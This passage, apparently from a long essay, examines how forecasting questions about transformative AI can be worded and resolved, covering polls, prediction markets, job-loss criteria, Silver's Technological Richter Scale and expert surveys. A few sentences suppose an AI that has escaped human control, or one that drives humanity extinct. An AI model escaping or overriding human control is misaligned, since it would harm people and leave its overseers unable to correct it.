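| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It is this low largely because the definition requires AI to do nearly all tasks, including physical ones, cheaply and on a large scale. That requirement adds the steps on running costs, robots and chip production. Without those three steps, the same estimates would multiply to about 9%. The essay stresses that its bar is much higher than massive progress in AI, and higher even than AGI that is undoubtedly superhuman but expensive.

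Critics have mostly attacked the method. Years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which listing enough stages can make almost any outcome look improbable. His example was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each and 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

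Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this by making each estimate conditional on the steps before it. The dispute is over whether they raised the later estimates enough. If AI algorithms worked and cost less than $25 an hour to run, there would be an enormous incentive to build chips, and AI could help with the engineering, so 46% for chip production looks low. People also hesitate to give any step 98%, and slightly lower estimates can greatly reduce the product. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 79% for the product to reach even 10%, and they consider such confidence unreasonable for several of the steps on their list.

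Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. An AGI could matter enormously even if it learned no faster than people do, since one copy could learn a job and developers could then duplicate it. Robots are necessary only because the contest's definition covers nearly all valuable tasks. Under Karnofsky's looser definition, an AI confined to computers could count as transformative long before robots could do physical work such as plumbing cheaply. The 0.4% may be too low even for the contest's definition, and it does not estimate the chance that AI transforms the world by some other route.

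## "Life-changing for ordinary people"

A list of abilities describes what an AI system can do. Someone who cares more about the consequences could ask about them directly, for example "Will AI be life-changing for ordinary people by 2035?" This question seems easy to understand and doesn't require tests involving Atari games or model cars, but two people could agree on every fact about the world of 2035 and still give opposite answers.

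People who say that AI will change everything speak on "two entirely different scales of imagination", according to Ren and Khoja's *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025). Most listeners picture automated customer service, AI help with coding and some workers retraining for other jobs. Ren and Khoja expect AI to overtake humans at almost all intellectual work within a few years, and then to do science and engineering well enough to reshape the physical world. On 30 December 2025 they gave a 75% chance that the world economy would double within some four-year period ending before the end of 2040, and a 40% chance that civilisation would by then use more than 100 times as much energy as in 2025.

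Automated customer service could be life-changing for someone who works in a call centre. Only the larger picture would count as transformative AI.

### What the phrase leaves open

A software tester in Ohio and a subsistence farmer in Malawi are both ordinary people, but AI could upend the tester's life years before it reaches the farmer's. A writer who has middle-income Americans in mind is asking about people who are rich by world standards. The share of people who must be affected also matters, since a question that requires half of all adults may resolve Yes many years later than one that requires one in ten.

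"Life-changing" also leaves open how large the change must be and whether it must be good. An assistant that saves someone half an hour of paperwork a day is pleasant, but the change may be too small to count. Someone who loses their job to a chatbot may then lose their house, which is certainly life-changing, but many people use the word only for good changes.

The resolver's choice of comparison also matters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. One question asked how employment in a sample of white-collar occupations would change. The median expert expected growth of 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. On that forecast, these occupations would gain jobs but may well end up with fewer than they would have had without AI. Only the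 comparison with a world without AI isolates AI's effect, and nobody can observe that world. Before-and-after figures are easy to look up, but they mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates, wars and an ageing population.

Somebody also has to judge whether a change was large. The question becomes an opinion poll if people judge for themselves, and an observer's answer depends on who the observer is. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In a comparable 2025 Pew Research Center survey, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. Both surveys asked whether the impact would be good, not how large it would be, but experts and the public would probably disagree about size too. The practitioners in the first survey and the experts in the second also differ by 23 points,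 so a decision to let experts judge would still leave open which experts.

### Five hard cases

A question writer could turn the phrase into at least four different criteria:

- Some people: the technology has drastically changed the lives of at least some people who are neither rich nor specialists.
- Own account: more than half of a country's adults say that it has changed their lives a great deal.
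- Ten-year comparison: an observer finds that, because of the technology, more than half of adults live very differently from ten years earlier.
- Removal: more than half of adults would live very differently if someone took the technology away.

The table applies these to five cases, treating each as if it were AI's doing.

| Case | Some people | Own account | Ten-year comparison | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
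| Smartphones | Yes | Probably | Yes in the 2010s, no today | Arguably |
| Electricity in a rich country today | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| A cure for a rare disease | Yes | No | No | No |
| The loss of one occupation | Yes | No | No | No |
| The 2026 AI proofs | Only if mathematicians count as ordinary | No | No | No |

A cure for a rare fatal disease would change the lives of patients who have it, but hardly anyone else would notice. The European Union defines a rare disease as one that affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people. Automating a whole occupation would affect more people, but still not most. The United States had about 2.7 million customer service representatives in May 2024, which was under 2% of its jobs. If AI took over all of that work, more than 98% of workers would keep their own jobs, although nearly everyone would notice a difference when they phoned their bank.

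The mathematical proofs are the most awkward case, because they show a huge advance in AI that has almost no effect on daily life. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

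Mathematicians' working lives may change permanently. But engineers had been solving the Navier–Stokes equations approximately for decades without needing to know whether an exact solution could reach infinite speed. Number theorists had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true.

Forecasters had expected such results much later. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The question may not have resolved yet, because it requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. If people testify that AI helped them, a majority of a five-mathematician panel must also agree that those people probably couldn't have found the solution without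 it.

Ren and Khoja were more optimistic, giving a 70% chance that at least four of the seven Millennium problems would be solved by 2040. The two AI results and the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002, bring the number solved to at least three. Ren and Khoja also gave an 85% chance that AI would produce a number theory paper worthy of *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by the end of 2029. To count, the AI must work without detailed guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not qualify.

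None of these proofs would have justified a Yes resolution in a market on whether AI had changed ordinary people's lives. Forecasters should still have raised their probability of Yes, because Karnofsky's 2016 definition includes AI that could do the research behind a new industrial revolution, and the proofs are strong evidence that AI can do at least some kinds of research better than people.

### How a large change comes to look normal

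Electricity gets a "Doubtful" in the table because hardly anyone in a rich country remembers life without it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* mentions light bulbs and telephones as products of electricity that people now take for granted. Someone who moved from oil lamps to electric light in 1925 could describe the difference, but their grandchildren would probably name a marriage or an illness if a pollster asked what had changed their lives.

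People can also adjust within a few years, before a new generation grows up. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews on almost any topic at the level of a capable PhD student. It handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and it makes a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a record label's. Few people in 2015 would have called that slow, but by 2025 chatbots could already do enough of it that the rest looked like a modest step.

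The date of judgement therefore matters. If a resolver decides in 2035 whether AI has changed people's lives, they will have spent ten years getting used to AI. A gradual change is especially easy to miss, since no single year looks very different from the one before.

The institute's scenarios partly address this problem by tying many abilities to a fixed date. For example, they require a novel that "current (2025)" publishers would accept, or work that costs no more than a human professional's salary in 2025. In December 2030, when the panel chooses the scenario that best matches events, its members will at least have a written description of the 2025 standard. A question about daily life could likewise describe an ordinary week in 2025 (hours of paid work, housework, time with a doctor or teacher) and ask how much of it has changed.

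The removal test avoids the problem of memory. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* uses a related idea, "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Removing electricity, for example, would very likely kill enormous numbers of people by disrupting healthcare and trade, even if they rarely think about electricity while it works.

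But people can depend on something that made little difference to them. The same paper's more benign example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s and which nobody has managed to replace. Switching to another layout would annoy hundreds of millions of people, but their lives would have been much the same if typewriter makers had picked a different one. A resolver who uses the removal test therefore has to set aside the disruption of switching and ask what life would be like once people had adapted.

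Someone judging the question at a late date might also call AI "normal" without meaning that it is unimportant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses the word to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, not a superintelligent agent that decides its own future. Someone could hold that view and still think AI had changed nearly everyone's life.

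### Which readings are necessary, and which are sufficient

A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution could hardly happen without drastically changing some ordinary people's lives, so the "some people" reading is a necessary condition for transformative AI. It is far from sufficient, because a cure for a single rare disease would meet it.

Satisfying the "own account" reading is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to be transformative. Smartphones would probably pass, but few people think they matter as much as the invention of farming. People might also live through a real transformation and answer No because they have got used to it or credit something else, such as a government or a lucky career move.

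Electricity shows why the ten-year comparison and the removal test aren't sufficient either. It would have passed the ten-year comparison in many towns in the early twentieth century, and it passes the removal test today. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* ranks electricity below the agricultural and industrial revolutions, on the grounds that it didn't by itself change the nature of civilisation or shift measures of human well-being as sharply. A question writer could require a change as large as the industrial revolution, but that would only restate the definition of transformative AI and give the resolver nothing new to check.

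These two readings come closer to being necessary conditions, since a transition that large would eventually alter most people's lives. But that could take a long time. In 1800 the industrial revolution was well under way in Britain, while a farmer in China lived much as his grandparents had. Forecasting questions have deadlines, so these conditions may not be met in time even if the transition is under way.

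Suppose AI powerful enough to set off such a transition is certain to arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2040, with every date in those 14 years equally likely. Suppose also that most people's lives change seven years after it arrives. A question asking whether most people's lives have changed by the end of 2040 then has a 50% chance of resolving No, even though the AI is certain to arrive by that deadline. In the notation of the previous section, P(R|T) is 0.5.

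Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts that in most futures, superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. It argues that AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level in many fields within a few years, and has less far to go to surpass the best humans. In chess and Go, only a few years passed between programs first beating professionals and programs beating everyone. Games may be a poor guide, because a program can play itself millions of times with a clear result each time, which isn't true of running a hospital. The essay also accepts that shortages of computing power or limits of current methods could slow the last stretch. Still, the conclusion requires only that AI improve faster than institutions adopt it, and mathematics in 2026 fits that pattern.

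Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and relations between states with little effect on most people's routines. A Canadian dentist in 1960 got up, went to work and came home much as he would have done without them. An AI that gave one government a decisive military advantage could also leave daily life largely unchanged, and so could an AI that had escaped human control but not yet acted.

If humanity died out, the question would never resolve, because there would be no ordinary people left to ask. Ren and Khoja allow for this in their question about energy use, which resolves Yes if civilisation on Earth passes the threshold, even if humans are extinct and AI systems are running the machines.

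Several of their other questions also don't measure changes to ordinary life, even where those changes would seem to matter most. They gave a 75% chance that a therapy that substantially slows or reverses ageing would exist before 2040, provided humanity survives. Such a therapy would change a great many lives, but the criteria require only good results in at least 100 trial participants. They gave the same probability, on similar conditions, to a meaningful two-way conversation between a human and a dolphin or whale, which would be astonishing but would barely affect most people's daily lives.

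### Counting the people who use AI every day

A simpler approach is to count users. In Manifold's *Will more than half the US population actively work with AI daily*, traders forecast whether this would happen by 2027. They soon realized they didn't know what "daily" meant, even though the question looks far easier to settle than one about changed lives.

One trader asked whether a person could skip an occasional day, or use AI on just 51% of days, and still count as a daily user. The market's creator replied that daily meant daily, "not once or twice a week", which left unclear whether someone who uses it four or five days a week would count. The trader then proposed that the market resolve Yes if more than 169 million people use AI on an average day.

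These versions can give different answers. Suppose 30% of people use AI every day, another 30% use it four days a week, and the remaining 40% never use it. If people must use it every day, the figure is 30% and the market resolves No. If they must use it on more than half of days, the figure is 60% and it resolves Yes. If the market counts users on an average day, the figure is 30% plus four-sevenths of 30%, or about 47%, and it resolves No. "Population" raises a similar problem because it includes babies. If children were left out of the count of users, about two-thirds of adults would have to use AI to make up half the population.

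The creator explained that to "actively work with" AI meant logging on to ChatGPT or a similar service, for a job or for pleasure. Asked what counted as AI, he gave a general definition that required a system to pursue a goal in unfamiliar circumstances. The trader pointed out that a language model trained to predict the next word might not qualify, because it has no goal. Software that recommends videos might qualify, which would make nearly everyone online a user already. The creator ruled out a "glorified google search" but would accept an agent that could act on its own. Another trader expected a Yes because companies such as Walmart and McDonald's would use software to suggest tasks to their staff, which hardly fits the creator's idea of logging on.

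Questions written by professionals can also be ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many classroom hours American schoolchildren would spend with AI tutoring or teaching tools, but left the answers out of its analysis because forecasters had read the question in opposite ways.

Usage was still low in the institute's baseline figures. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 4.1% of American work hours in November 2024, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Panellists had seen a figure of 2% from an earlier version of the same study. In a July 2025 poll, 6% of American adults said they used AI for companionship at least once a day. The work and companionship figures both predate the AI agents of 2026, so current use is probably much higher. In the 2025 surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist 18% of work hours by 2030, while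 the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship daily by 2030, and 30% by 2040.

Measuring the share of work hours that AI assists avoids the argument about what "daily" means, but it doesn't show how widely the use is spread. The share would be 18% if every worker used AI for 18% of their hours, or if 18% of workers used it all day and the rest never did.

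Usage figures also don't measure how much people's lives have changed. Someone may use AI every day to tidy their emails and otherwise live as before. Someone else may never open a chatbot but survive cancer because of a drug that AI discovered, or lose their job to software that only their employer uses. Daily use by most people is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to be life-changing, let alone transformative. It is useful mainly as an early sign, since ordinary people will probably start using AI before it reorganises their lives.

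### Jobs lost "in at least three major industries"

Losing a job is a bigger change than gaining an app, so a criterion about displaced workers seems closer to what people mean by "life-changing". Manifold's *will ai really take over jobs someday* resolves Yes if there is clear evidence by the end of 2030 that AI has "permanently replaced significant portions of jobs" in at least three major industries. It stood at 87% on 24 March 2026, but traders had staked only 551 mana on it, about half of what a single new user receives, so the price is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

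The loss of a single occupation might still meet the three-industry requirement, which is sensibly meant to exclude it. Banks, insurers and shops all employ customer service representatives, so if AI took over that occupation, it could displace workers in three industries. The resolver would have to decide whether those jobs made up a "significant portion" of each industry, because the criteria give no percentage. The criteria also don't define a "major industry".

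The conditions for Yes and No also overlap. The market resolves No if AI "primarily augments rather than replaces work", but AI could replace a third of the workers in three industries while only assisting people in all the others, which would meet both conditions. No one can confirm in December 2030 that a job has gone permanently, since employers sometimes rehire people after a failed experiment with automation. Below the criteria, the creator has added in capital letters that he means "if a job turns AI", which, read literally, would require only one job.

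The sources named in the criteria are employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* reports, and surveys by McKinsey or Goldman Sachs. None of these directly measures how many jobs AI has permanently replaced. The Bureau's figures show how many people work in each occupation, but not why the number changed. For example, the number of customer service representatives fell by nearly 5%, from 2,858,710 in May 2023 to 2,725,930 in May 2024. Some of that drop may be due to chatbots and some to companies moving call centres abroad. The *Future of Jobs* reports rely heavily on employers' expectations, and employers may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the role of AI.

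Question writers can avoid the dispute about causes by leaving AI out of the criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute does this when it asks only how the Bureau's employment totals will change for 16 occupations, including lawyers, electricians and waiters. Wagers on the unemployment rate also leave AI out. Both are easy to resolve, but a recession could produce the same result as AI.

Even a perfect measure of job displacement would not show whether AI had transformed the world. Three industries could shed workers who found similar jobs elsewhere within a year. AI could also transform the world with little displacement if it mainly led to many new scientific discoveries, or if laws kept people in jobs where they had almost nothing left to do. The criterion would detect one important way for AI to change ordinary lives, and only after it had happened on a large scale.

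### Ranking AI against the wheel and the VCR

A question can compare AI with inventions whose effects people already know, instead of measuring a particular effect. The statistician Nate Silver proposed a scale for this, the Technological Richter Scale, in his book *On the Edge*. As on the earthquake scale, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and the higher levels are correspondingly rarer.

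Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024) quotes Silver's definitions of the scale's levels. Level 1 is a passing thought in the shower. A level 5 invention is a commercial success that matters within its category, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers. Level 6 inventions range from Post-it notes to the VCR. Level 7 inventions, such as credit cards and social media, have a measurable effect on everyday life, and level 8 inventions, such as electricity and the car, disrupt the whole of society. Level 9 is for the few inventions that changed the course of history, including fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. A level 10 technology begins a new epoch for the planet, and Silver's example is AI taking over humanity's dominant position.

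Silver's definitions first mention everyday life at level 7, far below a transformation. He also puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because of what they could do, while admitting that their impact on daily life isn't obvious to people in a country under a superpower's protection. An AI that was mostly dangerous could therefore score 9 on this scale without meeting any test based on changes to people's lives.

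People disagree about how to rate past inventions, which makes them unreliable reference points for a new one. Silver places the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thought this absurd and polled his Twitter followers, who overwhelmingly ranked the blockchain below various level 6 inventions. In the same series of polls, electricity easily beat the internet and the car, although Silver puts all three at level 8.

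Two judges with identical views about AI could also give different scores, depending on whether they counted the impact it had already had or the impact it was bound to have. Mowshowitz argued in 2024 that AI would reach level 8 even if it never improved again, once companies had built it into everything. In the same essay, he accepted that it had not yet had as much impact as the inventions at level 7.

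*AI Risk and the Technological Richter Scale* (Reeves, 2025) is a newsletter issue about the scale, in which readers can "drag some hexagons around to predict the future". Silver's own chart for AI likewise spreads the possible outcomes over both the size of the impact and how good or bad it would be. Separating the two is an improvement on "life-changing", which could describe either a cure or a catastrophe.

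The Forecasting Research Institute turned the scale into a survey question in the summer of 2025. It asked for the probability that AI would fall into each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040, judged by its "net impact on human society" compared with past technologies. The word "net" makes Silver's scale less clear, because it could mean either that great benefits and great harms add up or that they cancel out. The institute also changed the examples, adding the Industrial Revolution to level 9.

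In April and May 2026 it asked again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities for experts and for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments:

| Level by the end of 2040 | Comparable with | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Social media, credit cards, the VCR | 30% | 34.5% |
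| 8 | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Level 9 includes both of the revolutions in the definition of transformative AI, so the experts' combined 35% for levels 9 and 10 is about as close as a survey has come to a probability of transformative AI by 2040. In 2025 the combined figure was 32% for experts and 22% for the public. This measure is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of transformative AI, because level 9 also includes the wheel, and an AI comparable to the wheel might not amount to another industrial revolution.

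The institute also reports an average level. Among people who answered both times, it rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. A reader might conclude that experts expect AI to be about as important as electricity. But on a scale where each step means ten times the impact, the average level is very different from the average impact. If level 8 counts as 1 unit, level 9 counts as 10 and level 10 as 100. The experts' probabilities then give an expected impact of

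0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75 units,

plus a negligible amount from the lower levels. That corresponds to about level 9.1, and 80% of it comes from the 11% chance of level 10. Nobody should take the factor of ten too literally, as Silver gives no unit in which to measure the impact of the wheel. The calculation does show that "experts expect an 8" leaves out most of what their own forecasts imply.

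Mowshowitz would dispute the 24% for level 9 in particular. He finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at that level, because he thinks any AI that important would be smarter than people, or could help build something that was, and would soon reach level 10. The experts put more than twice as much probability on level 9 as on level 10. Either they expect AI's progress to level off after it has changed history, or they think level 10 would come only after 2040.

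The institute states that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", so no event can show who is right. In the 2025 survey, it offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations and none for accuracy. It could have made the question checkable by asking what level the panel would choose in 2040. It does this for AGI by asking panellists to forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. However, such a question would measure expert opinion in 2040, after experts have had 15 years to get used to AI.

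The survey is better evidence of how opinions have moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual weaknesses of expert surveys, including the effects of wording and of who agrees to take part. It suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Between the two rounds, 74% of participants moved by no more than one level, 15% moved further up and 11% further down. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Participants gave all these answers before autumn 2026, when AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem.

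## Public awareness, opinion polls and company announcements

Some question writers ask whether people have noticed a change from AI, because anyone can check a newspaper's lead story or a poll result. They leave the size of the change out of the criteria because there is nowhere to look it up. They assume that everyone would notice a change as big as the industrial revolution.

### Would everyone notice?

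The assumption has three parts:

- A transformation would change things that ordinary people or journalists can see.
- The people who saw the change would connect it with AI.
- They would say so in the place where the resolver will look, and before the deadline.

If all three were certain, public notice would be a necessary condition for transformative AI. But if they hold with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, each given the ones before it, the question would resolve Yes only about half the time after a real transformation.

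People can fail to notice large changes that happen far up a supply chain. Shortly before the First World War, chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps grow food for roughly half the world's people. Most of them have never heard of the process, because they see only ordinary bread and rice. AI could spread in a similar way through stock control, chip design and insurance pricing, and customers would notice only slightly lower prices for some things.

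People who do see a change may attribute it to something other than AI. If a factory closes because a competitor abroad has automated with AI, local people will probably blame the owners or trade policy. Journalists also prefer events to trends. The industrial revolution took decades, so it would not have been the main news in any particular week.

Public attention is even less reliable as a sufficient condition. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Newspapers around the world covered the story. Google rejected the claim and later fired him, but hardly anything else changed. A panic, a marketing campaign or a hoax could attract just as much attention.

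### Three days at the top of the news

Manifold's *When will an AI-related event dominate the mainstream news cycle* tries to rule out the weaker kinds of attention. It resolves to the first calendar year in which a story about a specific AI advance or consequence is the lead story on at least two major outlets for three days in a row. The story has to be directly about what AI can do, how it behaves or what it has caused. The creator gives these examples:

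| Would count | Would not count |
|---|---|
| An AI solves an open problem in mathematics or physics, or makes another major breakthrough, on its own | A company releases a new model |
| An AI appears to show agency, emotion or sentience | A chief executive warns about AI risk |
| A chatbot leads several users to harm themselves, or sets off a panic or a social movement | Congress holds hearings or passes a law on AI |
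| An AI decision causes major unintended harm, or investigators trace an economic crash to AI | A political scandal involves AI-made media |
| An AI-written novel or film wins a major award | Commentators discuss AI's economic impact, with no single defining event |

As of 30 October 2025, only sixteen people had traded, and they gave a 44% chance to 2026, 15% to 2027 and 3% to "Never", which here means not before 2041.

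The last exclusion in the table is sensible if the aim is to avoid arguments over think pieces, but it also rules out the most likely form of slow transformation. AI could come to do a third of office work between 2027 and 2035 without a "single defining event". A repeat of the LaMDA affair, however, could count because the AI only has to *appear* sentient.

Some events fit both categories. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 fits the mathematics example almost perfectly, but the public learned of it through a company announcement. To count, it would also have needed to be the lead story for three days, and reporters have little new to say about a proof after the first day.

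The outages of November 2026 are a harder case. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

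A resolver would first have to decide whether the outages were one story. A week of failures could easily fill three days of front pages, but if the outages were unrelated, each would need its own three days. The resolver would then have to find something AI had done. Nobody reported that an AI decision had brought down a network, so on a strict reading the outages don't count.

However, AI was indirectly linked to the National Security Agency's outage. AI systems had been finding software flaws so quickly that organisations were rushing to patch them, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the outage. That is arguably a "consequence" of AI, the word used in the market's main rule, although it doesn't match the example about an AI decision. The market's creator decides borderline cases and promises to follow the spirit of the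 question, "when the world truly feels like 'AI has arrived'". If the creator had gone by the public mood that week, they might have chosen Yes.

Either answer would be misleading. A Yes would mostly reflect a suspicion, for which officials had no evidence, that AI had caused outages at airlines and banks. But a No would leave out AI's real effect on how large institutions run their computers, an effect few stranded passengers could have seen.

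### AI Digest's surveys

Polls are a more regular measure than headlines because pollsters ask the same question every month or year, whether or not anything has happened. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, has used polls in its yearly forecasting surveys. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the first survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of it through the site's newsletter and social media.

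These forecasters expected a great deal from AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The survey asked them about five AI benchmarks, four risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, the revenue of AI companies and one opinion poll. For the benchmarks and the poll, the results were:

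| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
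| Americans naming technology as the most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks overall but expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. They overestimated the rise in public concern in the poll, expecting it to more than quadruple when it rose by about half. Some of those who answered 5% or more expected job losses and worries about AI safety to increase concern. Someone who read only the poll result would have concluded that 2025 was a quiet year for AI.

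### The most important problem

The poll question comes from Gallup, an American polling company: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended (Gallup, 2026), so people have to think of an answer themselves, and they may name more than one problem. AI Digest used the share of answers that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology".

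AI Digest would settle Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* by averaging the latest four monthly results available at the end of 2025. If Gallup added a separate category for AI, AI Digest would add the two figures together, or use the larger one if it couldn't rule out that some respondents appeared in both. Without this rule, a change in Gallup's categories could have made concern about AI seem to fall.

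The measure is still very coarse. Gallup reports *Most Important Problem* results in whole percentages, with an asterisk for anything below 0.5%. The survey's outcome of 0.625% equals the average of two months at 1% and two months with an asterisk, if each asterisk counts as 0.25%. Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 adults, so 1% is around ten people, and one or two more respondents can change an asterisk to 1%.

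A low figure also doesn't mean that an issue has little impact. In April 2025, as Binksmith and colleagues point out, abortion, terrorism and taxes were all at the 1% level, yet nearly every American adult pays taxes. Respondents name an issue only if they consider it a problem and it comes to mind before their other worries.

When a pollster mentions AI first, the answers are very different. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A question writer could choose this poll to get a large number or Gallup's to get a small one, and in either case truthfully say the question measured public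 concern about AI.

Gallup's figures also depend on what else is in the news. *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who named immigration fell from 19% in December 2025 to 10% in January 2026, then rose back to 20% in February, with increases among supporters of both parties and among independents. Immigration itself can hardly have changed that much in two months. People usually name only one or two problems, so a war or a jump in prices could keep AI near the bottom of the list in the month a question resolves.

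Worry also fades when people get used to something. Just after the attacks of September 2001, nearly half of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. By 2025 hardly anyone gave that answer, though the airport checks introduced after the attacks were still in place. A forecasting question about poll answers in a single month of 2035 could miss a change that dominated the polls in 2030 and was still present.

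The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Gallup figure is "a bit of an awkward metric". She would rather track AI's median rank among issues, but knows of no regular poll that measures it. A rank would show AI rising even if its share of answers stayed near 1%, although it would still depend on the other issues. For December 2026, she expected 2% of people to name technology, with a 20% chance of more than 7%.

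Expectations for later years have fallen. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) asks what the figure will be in January 2028, counting AI and computer technology together. The estimate fell from 19.3% on 11 August 2025 to 11.7% by 3 July 2026, although AI became far more capable in the meantime. The drop probably reflects what forecasters learned about the poll more than what they learned about AI.

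People who expect AI to transform the world soon may also expect the public to be slow to react. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff did particularly well compared with other forecasters on the Gallup question, where public concern had grown more slowly than the typical forecaster expected.

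### Whether people approve of AI

AI Digest's survey added a question about attitudes to AI for 2026. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* copies that question's criteria. The resolver takes the latest suitable YouGov poll of Americans and subtracts the share who think the drawbacks of AI greatly or somewhat outweigh the benefits from the share who think the reverse. The previous result was −11 percentage points. On 19 April 2026, traders gave about an 86% chance of a result below zero, including an 11% chance of one below −30.

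Net sentiment doesn't measure the size of AI's impact. It is zero if 10% of people approve, 10% disapprove and the rest don't care, but it is also zero if AI has drastically changed everyone's life and half are pleased while half are displeased. The question is a reasonable way to track opinion, which is why AI Digest included it, but a forecaster who treated it as a proxy for transformation wouldn't know whether to expect a rise or a fall.

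The criteria accept two wordings, one about benefits and drawbacks and one about positive and negative effects on society. Eli Lifland, the named judge, may also accept another wording he considers comparable. If YouGov runs nothing comparable in the second half of 2026, AI Digest will close the question as ambiguous. This flexibility means the question can still be resolved if YouGov makes small changes, but the choice of wording can affect the result more than a year of real change in public opinion.

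Cotra cites a poll by the political analyst David Shor in which optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 points. For *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, Change Research asked people who said AI had changed their lives whether the change was mostly good or bad, and "mostly bad" led by 4 points. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a February 2026 YouGov poll in which 17% expected AI's effects on the American economy to be positive and 45% expected them to be negative, a gap of 28 points.

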